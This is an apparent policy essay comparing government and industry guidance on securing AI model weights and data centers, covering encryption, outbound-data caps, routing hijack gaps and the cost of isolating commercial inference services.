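*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) is the main joint guidance from the US and its allies. According to SecurityWeek, agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance issued it with national security uses in mind, though any organization can apply it. It recommends that operators use the latest version of TLS for data in transit, encrypt stored weights, and keep the keys in a hardware security module. It also recommends using signatures and checksums to confirm where each file came from and that nobody has changed it, and being able to disconnect all inbound connections to a model in an emergency.

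An organization that followed this advice would get most of the protection described in the earlier transfer example. The extra encryption depends on who holds the file key and how the key reaches the site, but the guidance is less specific about both.

In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft of Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. Guo and Tomlinson write that AI data centers still lack established standards and best practices, and they present the draft as groundwork for later guidelines. It covers the computing environment and leaves buildings, staff and suppliers to other work. They note that some high-security sites can limit how fast data enters and leaves. They also warn that attackers can intercept traffic between data centers that train a model together, but their list of possible solutions includes no specific measure for those links.

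Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging customers' prompts and the model's answers at the gateway, to catch people who try to copy a model by querying it at scale. This conflicts with encrypting prompts all the way to protected hardware, because the gateway then can't read them. Logging also creates a store of readable conversations, like the prompt samples that an outsider downloaded from Together AI. An operator could keep the logs inside the protected environment or delete them after a short time, but the draft doesn't settle how to weigh the risk of model copying against the risk of exposing conversations.

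| Document | Status | Protection in transit | Limit on outbound data | Protection against false routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Joint government guidance, April 2024 | Latest TLS, signatures and checksums | No specific limit | None specified |
| *AI Data Center Security Analysis* | NIST draft, July 2026 | End-to-end encryption in general terms | Mentioned as an option | None specified |
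| *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | Industry draft 0.1, March 2026 | Two encryptors in series between facilities | Required, threshold open | Only in general NIST text that it quotes |

None of the three tells an AI company to publish a strict route origin authorization, choose carriers that validate routes, or watch for false certificates. The omission is reasonable in the SL5 draft, whose network has no outside connections. A hijacker who diverted an encrypted link between two of its facilities would cause an outage but get only ciphertext. The omission is harder to defend in guidance for sites that serve the public, because TLS alone may not protect customers from a hijacker who obtains a valid certificate.

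The US government's advice on routing is in documents separate from the AI guidance. NIST's guide SP 800-189 covers route origin validation, and a White House roadmap of September 2024 urged networks to publish route origin authorizations. An AI company's security team could easily follow the AI guidance without reading either document. A short cross-reference would close much of this gap.

Serving also gets less attention than training. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* analyzes only training sites with one owner and one tenant, and warns that the problem multiplies when other functions, such as inference, are added.

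### Whether commercial services can afford this isolation

The case against strict isolation is strong for a mass-market API, whose customers expect answers within seconds, frequent improvements, and agents that can search the web. A service that generates a trillion tokens a day sends out roughly 4 terabytes of text, four times the size of the model in the example. If all of it left through one site, a cap on outbound data high enough for the service would let an intruder take the weights in six hours. Spreading the service over 100 sites would increase the time needed to steal the weights from one site to 25 days, but the developer would then have 100 copies to guard.

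In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that restricting information to compartments, as government secrecy programs typically do, would reduce productivity prohibitively, and that few frontier engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data center. She also listed as an open question whether inference could continue at all under SL5. The later draft reduces the need to relocate by allowing remote offices on the isolated network, though each office must meet the same physical standards. It also states that training one model across several sites may be infeasible.

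Isolating the weights would also leave the developer's methods exposed. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can centralize weights on guarded servers, but ideas spread through code, documents and conversations. They report that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a rival would need only an eighth as much computing power to reach the same performance after two years, without stealing any weights. An expensive defense would therefore preserve the developer's advantage only for a limited time.

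Supporters of isolation reply that it need not cover every model. The SL5 draft applies to models above a capability threshold that the developer sets, and lower-risk models can run outside the enclaves. The draft is mainly meant for a company that uses its best models internally for AI research, so that less of their value comes from selling answers. The task force wants companies to be able to switch to this level within six months of deciding to, which requires suitable buildings and chips years in advance. IAPS adds that building security in from the start is cheaper than retrofitting it. It also argues that companies will spend too little on their own, because much of the harm from a theft falls on national security and other firms.

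The reply is convincing for a small number of dangerous models with few users, but much less so for a public chatbot. An operator of a public service can still adopt parts of these designs at modest cost. It can give its programs no way to read out the weights, sign and encrypt every delivery, and set an outbound limit just above what each site needs. Anthropic's use of bandwidth limits shows that a commercial service can work under at least a loose cap, but not how tight the cap can become before customers notice.
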